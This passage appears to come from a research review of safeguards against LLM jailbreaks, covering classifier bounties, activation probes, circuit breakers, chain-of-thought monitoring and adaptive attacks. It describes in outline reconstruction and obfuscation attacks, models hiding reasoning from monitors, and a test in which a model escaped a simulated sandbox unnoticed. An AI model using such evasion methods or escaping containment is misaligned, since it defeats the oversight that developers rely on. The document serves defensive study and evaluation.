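The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier learns first from every token and later from the quantity used to decide when to stop.

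In a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the two classifiers together blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases, just over 1% of the attempts, the reply already contained harmful information when the classifier cut it off.

The reply classifier also did better on jailbreaks whose disguises were absent from the training data than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest two reasons. The disguises were new to the prompt classifier, but the replies were not necessarily unusual. Some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also made the model give garbled answers, which are easier to spot. The first reason is an example of the theoretical case for judging harm, since the prompts had changed more than the harmful content of the replies.

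### A bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and roughly 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

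For each question, the researchers collected replies from an unguarded model and had a language model list the key information in them. A model then graded each participant's answer by counting how many of those points it contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Four reports passed on the hardest question, and more than 30 passed on the easiest.

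This prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Its good result in the bounty is therefore weak evidence of how well a practical system would perform.

The researchers then built a version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. They also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the bounty's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The often-quoted figure of 0.38% therefore applies to a narrower system than the one that withstood the bounty's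 attacks.

Chemists would have noticed the classifiers' errors more than most users. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general-knowledge benchmark but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written by experts. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions, so the errors probably came partly from limited knowledge of chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system with these classifiers to the public for a week. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline, because it needed parts of the answer to one question and substantial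 changes for some others.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

### How much partial answers help

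Six answers out of ten may be worth much less to an attacker than 60% of a complete plan. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that an amateur succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant in the bounty, they assume that the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the others. The average chance of success per step is then

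0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with the unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with the guarded one. Completing them all is therefore tens of thousands of times less likely with the guarded model.

Most of this reduction comes from assuming that a single failure ends the project. The researchers acknowledge that a real amateur could recover from some mistakes. If the attacker gets two tries at each step with the same information, the chances become about 88% and 0.5%, and the reduction falls to a factor of about 190. That would still be valuable, but it is a much weaker basis for calling a system safe.

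### Two weaknesses in the first design

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that could get past the separate classifiers. Reconstruction attacks spread the harmful material through a longer text, so that no single part looks alarming, and rely on the model to reassemble it. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that a classifier would have to see the prompt as well as the reply to understand it.

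Such disguises can make the model less capable. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragmented requests with disguised replies.

Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. One attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, while the other left about half of it. Attackers would look for more attacks that preserve the model's ability, and Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbreak need not reduce the quality of the answers at all. The loss of ability hinders attackers, but developers can't count on it. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect substitute for the long practical instructions that a weapons project would need.

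### Judging the reply together with the prompt

The second generation replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the reply alongside the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model writes. If the prompt sets up a disguise, the classifier can use the prompt to interpret the reply. It may also recognise a fragmented request once the model begins to put the pieces together.

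Cunningham and colleagues gave the existing prompt classifier the reply as well as the prompt, which required no special training method. They think the classifier catches many reconstruction attacks because the reassembled text resembles the codes that prompt classifiers learn to block. If so, part of the improvement comes from the attack-specific rule about codes, and only part from better judgement of harm.

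To compare the designs, the researchers rebuilt the first one and ran a bounty on each, using eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the questions. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the rebuilt design and two in the exchange classifier, though the exchange classifier received only about a third as many queries. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, and it took 100 hours to find.

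Seeing the prompt may not explain the whole difference. The rebuilt design used a fairly small model to judge replies, while the exchange classifier used a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, for everything. A larger reply classifier might have helped even without seeing the prompt. The larger model also made the exchange classifier about 50% more expensive to run.

### Making the system cheaper

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers as a cascade. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that because it examines every exchange.

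In practice the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Some of this saving came from better software and newer models rather than the two-stage arrangement. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute to a third.

Since most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, the final system uses a probe there, which adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

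*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

These scores are log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. They are positive when *p* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.3, their scores are about 2.20 and −0.85. The weighted score is about 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.70. In the earlier cascade, the second classifier's low score alone would have determined the result. The weighted score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, but it can't help with an attack that the probe fails to pass on.

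### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues report these results, with computing cost relative to the rebuilt first design:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Relative computing overhead | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
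| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by weighted score | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the classifiers now need so little computation that overhead is no longer a serious argument against checking every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system that Sharma and colleagues described.

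The refusal rate for the final system comes from a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores real traffic but cannot block it. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in every million. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught 95 of them, about 19% of its flags would be correct, compared with 9% in the earlier example. The 0.05% includes any harmful queries that the system flagged correctly, so the false positive rate may be slightly lower.

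Anthropic describes this 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about 32%. The final system also refused somewhat more than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade did. The average over all users could hide a higher rate among scientists, since the researchers noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

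The evidence on robustness is much weaker than the rates per thousand queries suggest, because the final system's rate is based on a single finding. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, and the old design's rate of 0.0187 is well within that range. If the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large in favour of the new one would still appear about 15% of the time. The equivalent probability for the exchange classifier compared with the old design is about 25%.

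Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the old design, a difference this large would appear slightly less than one time in 20, which is moderate evidence of a real improvement. These calculations treat the findings as independent, but someone who has found one working attack can often find a second by varying it.

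Anthropic also changed the bounties before testing the two-stage cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their grading lists, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and stopped charging queries to participants' credits. Better information and larger rewards should make success more likely, but free access may lead people to send many more queries for each serious idea, which would lower the number of findings per thousand queries even if the classifier stayed the same. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

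### What paid attackers can show

Participants in the final bounty worked for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

Universal jailbreaks may still exist even though the attackers found none in 1,736 hours. If attackers find them at a constant average rate, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. A determined group might keep going that long, though a curious amateur would probably give up sooner.

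The two-stage cascade gives the best evidence of how far to trust such a result. In its bounty, no attack drew answers to all the questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore measured only what its participants could do under its rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) likewise reports that government testers, who had deeper access than bounty participants, found universal jailbreaks in versions of these classifiers.

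Automated attackers may soon make human hours a poor measure of effort. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that an automated system at Anthropic found more severe jailbreaks than the paid participants in 23 of 24 comparisons on the same eight questions.

In the first bounty, participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, because that was enough to earn the payment. Anthropic later added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail. Rewards of this size are unlikely to attract someone who plans to use a jailbreak or sell it for more, and such a person may also work longer and more secretly than a bounty hunter.

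In other respects a bounty is a harsher test than real life. Participants know the questions, learn how their answers scored and don't have to fear a ban. They also attack the specific system being tested, which makes a bounty a much better test than replaying old jailbreaks. A bounty is best at showing that a defence is weak, because one good report is enough, and it also provides useful examples for retraining. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is still running, is partly meant to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. The kind of rapid response that Peng and colleagues tested depends on such reports.

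Bounties can also uncover faults outside the classifier. One report in the first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the reply classifier raised a flag. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from similar faults that reliable infrastructure is itself a security requirement. But participants can find only the faults in the system they are given, so a bounty would not have exposed the lapse described in Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

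### Narrow rules and automated grading

All these results concern a small group of unusually well-defined harms. The bounty round announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered rewards of up to $25,000, but only for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A classifier trained on the same kind of synthetic data might do much worse on less clearly defined harms, such as manipulation.

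To detect misuse more generally, Anthropic now also has the guarded model review its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a short instruction after each reply to report whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm it is and how urgently a person should look at it. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, which also makes mistakes. A 1% false positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the weapons classifiers would have refused, so the method is better suited to selecting conversations for further review than to blocking them automatically.

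Automated grading adds uncertainty to the bounty results, since it can score answers too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports in the first bounty had exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded the questions to sound innocent, while others got the model to give very long answers, which earned points for their length. The researchers judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores implied.

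The researchers also sent a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safeguards. Only about 16% produced a passing answer, probably because so many prompts no longer asked the original question. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 14%, the prompt classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The classifiers clearly accounted for most of the reduction, but about five out of six prompts in the sample failed even without safeguards.

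The grader can also miss a real success. In the public challenge it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found, however, that correcting such errors would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. A more basic problem is that the grader counts matching details and doesn't measure whether someone could carry out the instructions. An answer that matches half the points on the list may lack the one detail that matters, or contain that detail and little else.

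## Experiments with signals from inside the model

In Anthropic's newest classifier system, a probe screens every exchange using the guarded model's activations rather than the text. The argument for using activations is that a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer it. If the model correctly answers a question written in code, the decoded meaning must have affected its computation somewhere, even if neither the prompt nor the reply contains a suspicious word. A separate classifier has to decode the text itself, and a small one may fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) cites a study in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher.

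The probe may still miss information that the activations contain. A linear probe adds up the activations with fixed weights, and there may be no set of weights that picks out the harmful meaning. A probe can also learn something that accompanies harm in its training data, such as a topic or a style of writing, and then fail when one occurs without the other. If the model deciphers a request only after it has begun to write, a probe that checks the prompt runs too early to detect the harm. If a user splits a task into harmless parts across several conversations, the activations in each conversation are those of a harmless request.

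### Scoring a reply token by token

At each token *t*, the guarded model produces a list of activations in every layer. Cunningham and colleagues join these lists into one long list ψₜ and compute a score:

*z*ₜ = *W*ᵀψₜ + *b*

Training sets *W*, which contains one weight for each activation, and the constant *b*. As in the first-generation classifiers, σ turns the score into a probability of harm.

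A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training they average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 harmless tokens each score −3 and one token scores 10. The token scoring 10 would on its own give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is about −2.2, which gives about 10%. In live use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives older scores less weight, so that the system has to store only one number between tokens.

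The probe and the earlier reply classifier also share a harder problem because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two training exchanges open with the same paragraph on the history of the dye industry, then one explains how to make a nerve agent and the other how to dye wool. The ordinary loss at each token, which training tries to minimise, is −ln *p* if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, where *p* is the probe's probability of harm.

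A language model computes each token's activations only from the text up to that point, so the activations in the shared paragraph are identical in both exchanges. The probe must therefore give the same *p* in both, and the combined loss, −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), is lowest at *p* = 0.5. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate an innocent paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that look most harmful. The weight of token *t* is

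*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

where the sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and they set it to 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −3 and −2 in its opening and 4 once the dangerous instructions begin. The weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. With equal weights, the average loss would be 1.73, nearly all of it from the opening. With the new weights it is 0.03, so training does little to raise the scores of the harmless opening. If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the weighting would increase the loss from 1.40 to 4.00. This heavy penalty suits a system in which one false alarm cuts off the whole reply.

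### Low cost and different mistakes

The probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, for which the probe uses 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

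Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get help with weapons. The training data included none of these people's attempts. The researchers compared the probe with the two exchange classifiers from their cascade. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

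With the probe in place, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, fewer than with the smaller classifier and only slightly more than with the larger one. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each helped, and doing both helped most.

Some attempts probably failed to get a harmful answer in the first place, so the 1.4% doesn't imply a detection rate of 98.6%. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as blocked even if the detector flagged it late in the reply. The attacks were recordings, so nobody had been trying to get past this probe.

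The most useful finding is that the probe and the larger classifier made less similar mistakes than the two classifiers did. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked the jailbreak attempts by each detector's score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers. They chose the weights for each average using the test data, which slightly inflates every result, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

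Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped for this kind of variety when they proposed monitors built in different ways. A probe seems to provide it with little compute, though an attack that confuses the guarded model could still affect both detectors.

### Finding one request in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes use only the prompt's activations, taken from one layer near the middle of the model.

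Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a harmful request may be a tiny part of a large body of code. A probe that averaged its token scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request.

Taking the highest score would find the harmful passage, but any one of a million harmless tokens could also score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, using weights learned in training, and takes the highest of these averages.

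The table compares this design with the simple average and with two general models that received the prompt and an instruction to classify it.

| Test | Simple average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
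| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Requests disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

The selected probe did well on long attacks even though it had learned only from short prompts. Another design did about as well after training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

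The last two rows test whether activations reveal harm even when a request is disguised, because the training data contained neither kind of disguise. The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than either general model did. But it missed 42% of the requests disguised as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that supplied its activations. Either the probe failed to pick out information that was in the activations, or Flash detects the harm in a story only when prompted to check for it.

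Kramár and colleagues ranked the detectors by a combined error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They write that one probe outperformed all the language models, but in their main table two of those models, Flash (2.0%) and Pro (2.2%), have lower error than the best probe (2.4%) and the selected one (2.6%). Differences this small may be due to chance.

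The probes' clear advantage is cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower than Flash's. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods. They used the selected probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the roughly 8% of prompts in between to Flash. This gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were again wide.

Better design reduced the probes' error much more than repeated training did. Training the same design 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the best version typically cut the error by about 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the simple average with the best design cut the error from 6.4% to 2.5%. In an automated search, a language model repeatedly revised the probe's program, trying about 2,500 designs, and found one that did about as well as the selected probe.

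Google has used these findings in probes that now run on Gemini. A probe with a false positive rate of 0.7%, like the selected one, would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts, so its flags need a second check before anyone acts on them.

### Combining several layers

A model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and enforcement. When they put harmful requests inside misleading framings, the models' refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of probes on the middle layers fell by only 6%. This is fairly direct evidence that misleading framing can stop a model from refusing without removing the signs of harm from its activations.

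Their detector, Sentinel, uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has processed all of it. Liu and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. They train a small probe on each layer and keep the layers whose probes best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.
2. They test these probes on many altered versions of harmful prompts and drop any layer that responds in much the same way as one already chosen. Five to eight layers remain, depending on the model.
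3. They join the activations from the remaining layers and train one small classifier on them.

The second step matters because different layers miss different alterations. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, early layers responded more to changes in sentence form and late layers more to role-play.

Sentinel takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt. Averaged over four sets of test prompts, its accuracy was between 90% and 94% on each of six models. The same models got between 65% and 82% right when Liu and colleagues asked them to judge the prompts, and the content classifier Llama Guard 3 got 58%. On a collection of 5,000 jailbreaks, Sentinel scored 91%, while three other detectors that use a model's internals scored between 66% and 72%.

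The training data make these results hard to interpret. Sentinel's harmful examples were 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, and its harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. Three of the four test sets also concentrate on explicit or otherwise offensive content. On the fourth, which mixes tweets with other harmful requests, AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78. The 91% on jailbreaks is limited evidence of wide coverage, because it matches the share of those prompts that Liu and colleagues say their probes flagged. The collection therefore seems to contain only attacks, in which case a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 100%.

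Attackers can sometimes defeat detectors built on activations. When Sentinel's designers attacked their own detector, up to 58% of the attacks succeeded.

### Whether all jailbreaks leave one trace

If every jailbreak changed a model's activations in the same way, one probe could catch them all. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) argue for something close to this in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. They reduced the activations in each layer of eight models to 20 underlying patterns and trained a small classifier on the result. The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards, including in Mamba, which has a different architecture from the transformers that power most chatbots.

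However, most of their prompts were written by people and gave the model a persona or told it to ignore its rules. None were jailbreaks produced by automated search. At least three of the models had also never had refusal training, so they had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. In those models, the classifier must have detected how the prompts were written or what they asked for, rather than the failure of a safeguard.

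Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested a much wider range of attacks, using 35 methods and 300 harmful requests to make 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They ran these on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

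The probes did much worse on methods they hadn't trained on. Kirch and colleagues held each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. On four of the models, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe; guessing would give about 50%. On the fifth, Ministral, which has had no specific safety training, it ranged from 74% to 79%. In a 2024 version of the paper, which covered one model, Kirch, Field and Casper found that a linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on familiar methods to 64% on new ones. They also found that the activations of jailbreaks clustered by method.

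The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Every attempt in Kirch and colleagues' data contains a harmful request, so a perfect detector of harmful content would flag them all and could not tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Their result is good evidence that jailbreaks work in several different ways inside a model, but it provides little evidence about whether the harmful requests themselves leave a common sign.

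Other experiments suggest that detectors can often catch kinds of jailbreak that weren't in their training data. The selected Gemini probe caught nearly all the known jailbreaks, although it was trained on none of them. The detectors of Zhang and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues, which used plain harmful requests as examples, also worked on unseen jailbreaks. Developers who want a probe to cover new attacks should therefore train it to separate harmful content from harmless content, rather than successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The Gemini probe's trouble with stories suggests that even the signal for harmful content can be faint.

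### Disrupting harmful states

Some researchers have tried to interfere with harmful internal states instead of detecting them. The best-known method is circuit breakers, which Zou and co-authors introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They retrained a model so that its activations changed greatly for harmful content but barely for harmless text. When the retrained model began a harmful answer, it tended to lapse into nonsense. The method aimed to be attack-agnostic by targeting harmful states rather than particular prompts.

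Zou and co-authors reported that circuit breakers made attacks absent from the training much less successful, but *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) soon showed that attacks designed for the method could defeat it. Cunningham and colleagues mention circuit breakers as related work but don't use them in their system.

Kadali and Papalexakis took a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed or disabled, and made it skip the layers in which a prompt looked most like a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled replies as successes, and spoiled the replies to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Kirch and colleagues shifted their five models' activations in the direction that a probe associated with failed jailbreaks. On 100 plain harmful requests, average compliance fell from 21% to about 5%, compared with 12% after a short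 round of ordinary safety training. The change suggests that the probe had found something that affects the models' behaviour, not just a coincidence in the data.

Disruption garbles a reply without flagging it, so it can't lead to a ban or give the developer an example of a new exploit unless a detector is also running.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this signal as ordinary text. A model may restate a disguised request in plain words in its reasoning, which would make the harm easy to recognise. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls such monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warns that it may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

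A monitor can use written reasoning only if the model needs to write it and the text reflects what the model is doing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two rough measures of this: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

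The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has seen both changes in its tests of models before release. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), came out on 2 December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the report's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

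This control matters for jailbreaks because the attacker writes the instructions. But AISI tested it only with explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often models hide reasoning in ordinary use.

AISI also tested monitors that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These tests show how much a monitor may miss when it can't see the reasoning, though they concern agents and not people seeking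 harmful answers.

A model that no longer writes its reasoning still produces activations, so probes may become more important. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, listed activations and written reasoning among five sources of evidence about what a model is doing, and warned that such evidence could weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself and says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

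## Tests of complete safeguard systems with static and adaptive attacks

Companies usually run probes and classifiers alongside a model that already refuses many harmful requests, so an attacker has to get past several safeguards at once. Testing the whole system measures how often attacks get past all of them, but the result depends heavily on what the testers let the attacker do. In a static test, the testers write the attacks in advance and send them unchanged, while in an adaptive test the attacker can revise a failed attack and try again. A test that uses conversations of several messages is still static if the follow-up messages are fixed beforehand.

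Static tests can overstate protection because they usually allow one try per request, while a real attacker can keep trying. Their attacks also weren't written for the defence being tested, and its designers may have trained it against similar ones.

### Ten tries instead of one

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared static and adaptive attacks on two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. For the static test, they sent each request once. For the adaptive test, another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote its own prompts for the same goals, read the replies and had up to ten tries. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was harmful.

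The tests compared three defences. The self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message. Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat the text inside them as data, not as instructions. The layered defence does both, then has the same model reread its reply in a fresh context and replace it with a refusal if it seems harmful. This check is attack-agnostic because it judges only the reply.

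| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, up to ten tries | Llama, static | Llama, up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The percentages are the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded. On Qwen, the layered defence prevented 71% of successes in the static test but only 39% in the adaptive one. The drop was much smaller on Llama, from 82% to 75%. Spotlighting and the self-reminder performed equally well on Llama in the static test, but spotlighting failed about twice as often as the self-reminder once the attacker had ten tries.

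Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra tries. In a sample of 100 requests, the layered defence failed on 11 in the static test, 41 when the attacker had ten tries but couldn't see the replies, and 48 when it could. The difference between 41 and 48 could easily be due to chance. The attacker was a small model that saw only the first 500 characters of each reply, so a more capable one might learn more from them. Still, the result suggests that limiting the number of tries, for example by banning accounts, would help more than making refusals less informative.

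Replaying attacks that worked before is also a poor substitute for developing new ones. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen worked when Bayoumi and colleagues replayed them once against Llama with the same defence. They cite Nasr and co-authors' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for the finding that defences with strong results on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could adapt to them.

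### The gate and the check on replies

Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to spare ordinary users by applying their defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design. Requests it passed were about four times as likely to succeed as those it flagged, so the researchers dropped the classifier.

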